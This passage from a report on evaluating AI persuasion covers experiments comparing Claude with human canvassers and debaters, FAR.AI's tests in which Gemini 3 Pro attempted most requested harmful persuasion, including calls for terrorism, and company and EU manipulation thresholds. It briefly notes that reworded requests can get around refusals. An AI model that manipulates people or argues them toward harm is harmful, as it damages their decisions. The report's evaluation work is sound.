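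In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The ratio of the AI's effect to the canvassers' effect is much less certain than the difference between them. The AI raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers, with a 95 percent interval from 11.3 to 18.1. But only 341 people had the neutral chat, so the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is held at 14.7 pence, the AI could have been from about 2 to 11 times as effective as the canvassers.

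The researchers had also picked the AI model that did best in their earlier experiments and a prompt based on research into what makes people act. The canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, and nobody could paste in prepared text. The experiments show that well-prompted models beat these experts in text chats between strangers, but not how either would do on a doorstep. The researchers say experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

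### Speed and volume

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore included a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

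The researchers think the AI is more persuasive because it gives more information. Limits on its speed and length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so something else about long replies may explain some of the effect. They also applied both limits together, so we don't know which mattered more.

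The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, but it still wrote more per conversation. Its conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges on average, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. At 55 words per reply for the AI and 59 for a debater, that comes to about 350 words from the AI and 280 from a debater.

Whether speed and volume count as part of a model's capability depends on why someone is measuring it. People don't test a calculator at the speed of handwritten arithmetic, and a campaign that uses a chatbot gets its speed automatically. If capability means what a model can do when properly set to a task, the relevant result is the one without limits on speed and volume.

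But long replies help only where people will read them. Participants were paid for their time, but someone who gets a political text message while waiting for a bus may not read 294 words. The limited version is a better guide to settings like that, though it wouldn't show what happens in a spoken conversation. If evaluators report both results, readers can choose the one that fits their situation.

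A model that only ties with human experts is still a cause for concern. The coached debaters had about 16 hours of paid preparation over the two experiments and earned £30 an hour plus bonuses. A fraudster who could rent equally persuasive software for thousands of simultaneous conversations would gain a great deal, even if no conversation went better than one with a champion debater.

### Models that can persuade but refuse

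A model's willingness is how readily it attempts persuasion when asked. A willing model can have a low propensity for manipulative cues, because it can argue for something terrible in a calm, factual tone.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how willing models are to persuade. They instructed models to persuade a user of a statement, supplied an opening message in which the user disagreed, and counted how often the model tried. The statements ranged from "cake is better than pie" to calls for terrorism. The leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a serious crime, but in an earlier round of this test many of them readily argued that someone else should commit one.

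OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost none of the clearly harmful persuasion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90 percent of it when set to reason briefly and about 25 percent when set to reason at length. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 75 percent when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which called the conversation a research study. Willingness therefore also depends on the set-up, so a single attempt rate is no better than a single effect size at describing a model.

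These rates don't measure how well the arguments would work. Kowal and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically test on real people whether a chatbot could talk them into terrorism. A model that often refuses to persuade may also still be good at it. Claude Opus 4.6, a close relative of a model that refused nearly all the extreme requests, was the most persuasive model in the policy experiments and raised a large amount of money for charity.

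### What companies have decided to measure

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this level in September 2025 and still describes it as exploratory.

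The company also sets a lower alert threshold so that it has warning before a model reaches the critical level. It may release a model at the critical level only after an internal body accepts a written case that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The 2026 version added a lower tier for weapons and for loss of control over AI, covering harm that is significant but not severe, but there is no such tier for manipulation.

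Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British participants that compared flashcards with a persuasive chatbot that could use a list of manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It changed more minds than the flashcards on most measures, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the critical level concerns what a model can cause, the company relied mainly on the effects on people and concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold.

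Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds are the share of people who change their minds divided by the share who don't, so a ratio of 3.6 doesn't mean that 3.6 times as many people changed their minds. If the baseline, flashcards, changes 10 percent of minds, the model changes about 29 percent. If flashcards change 31 percent, as they did for opposing beliefs in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model changes about 62 percent. Readers need the baseline rate to interpret the ratio, but the written results give neither that rate nor the ratio that would trigger an alert.

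Kowal and colleagues criticise the comparison between the two Gemini models. The odds of belief change were on average roughly twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the intervals were so wide that the increase was not significant. They conclude that the newer model is probably more persuasive, which is a reasonable best guess, although such wide intervals rule out little in either direction.

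A study can fail to detect that one model's odds ratio is twice another's. Suppose that, for each of two models, 421 people talk to the model and a separate group of 189 read flashcards. Half of each group initially oppose the assigned position, and 31 percent of the opposed flashcard readers change their minds. The models' true odds ratios relative to flashcards are 1.8 and 3.6. If researchers compare each model with its own flashcard group and then compare the two ratios, they have about a 46 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If they instead randomly assign people to the two models and compare the two groups directly, the chance is about 94 percent. Most of the noise in the first method comes from the small flashcard groups, which aren't needed to rank the models.

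Finding no significant increase over the previous model is a poor safety test on its own. Five releases in a row could each be slightly more persuasive than the last without any single increase being significant. A safer test would set a maximum acceptable effect in advance and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. This would also give companies a reason to recruit more people, since larger samples narrow the interval.

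Google DeepMind's testing has since become more detailed. The manipulation part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up about 15 pages and includes a section on independent external testing. Still, an outside review of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, argues that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This matters especially for manipulation, because measured effects depend heavily on the choice of prompt, topic and baseline.

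Other companies classify persuasion differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and hacking as a capability that people could use for good or ill. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, originally included persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would address it through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This approach doesn't need an effect size, and no result in a persuasion experiment would trigger extra safeguards before a release under the framework.

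### Significant harm in the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

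The first ban requires nearly the whole five-link chain from the start of this report. It doesn't cover a chatbot that honestly argues someone into a disastrous investment, or one whose false deadline costs a customer a trivial sum. Akbulut and colleagues measure effects that fall short of significant harm, partly for ethical reasons and partly to detect many kinds of harm. They also note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society.

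Researchers are not allowed to cause significant harm to find out whether a system causes it, but the words "reasonably likely" allow them to infer it. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, someone who invested 45 units and picked the worse fund lost about 3.3 percent of the final payout, which amounted to pence. The same percentage of a £50,000 pension is about £1,660.

To argue that such a loss is likely, we would need to know whether the chatbot would still mislead people when that much was at stake. Researchers could repeat the experiment with prizes of £1, £10 and £100, paid by lottery, and see whether the chatbot's influence shrinks as the prize grows. If it hardly shrank, that would weaken the argument that people protect themselves when the stakes are high. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations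 about deeply held personal beliefs.

### Thresholds for outcomes and for behaviour

Supporters of outcome-based thresholds can point out that severe harm comes from what people do, and that counts of manipulative cues have so far predicted those actions poorly. A model that persuades by making many plausible claims might pass every check for appeals to guilt and false urgency, and only an experiment with people would show how persuasive it is.

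But such experiments are slow and expensive, and their results vary across subjects and countries. Estimating severe harm from an effect size also requires knowing how many people would have such conversations (often few) and how much each changed decision would harm them. An effect size doesn't show whether the model would help or harm people, since the same chatbot improved or worsened people's choice of fund depending on its instructions.

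Thresholds based on behaviour are more practical. A developer can test every new version before release, including on topics such as terrorism where it can't run experiments with people. It can also fix the problems it finds, as the near-zero attempt rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest. Those who think manipulation wrongs people whatever its results would want to limit the model's behaviour anyway.

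A model can pass a behavioural test and still be dangerous. Rewording a request may get around its refusals, and a model trained to avoid eight listed cues may remain just as persuasive without them. A strict limit on persuasion could also make a model worse at legitimate work, such as raising money for a charity or correcting a false belief about vaccines.

Both measures are useful because they inform different decisions. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the company publishes them, other people can train away the model's refusals. How carefully a company guards the weights should therefore depend on how persuasive the model is when it cooperates fully. Customers who can reach the model only through the company's service face its refusals and the company's monitoring, so for them its willingness to comply also matters. A very persuasive model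 that reliably refuses harmful requests might be safe to offer as a chatbot but unsafe to release for download.
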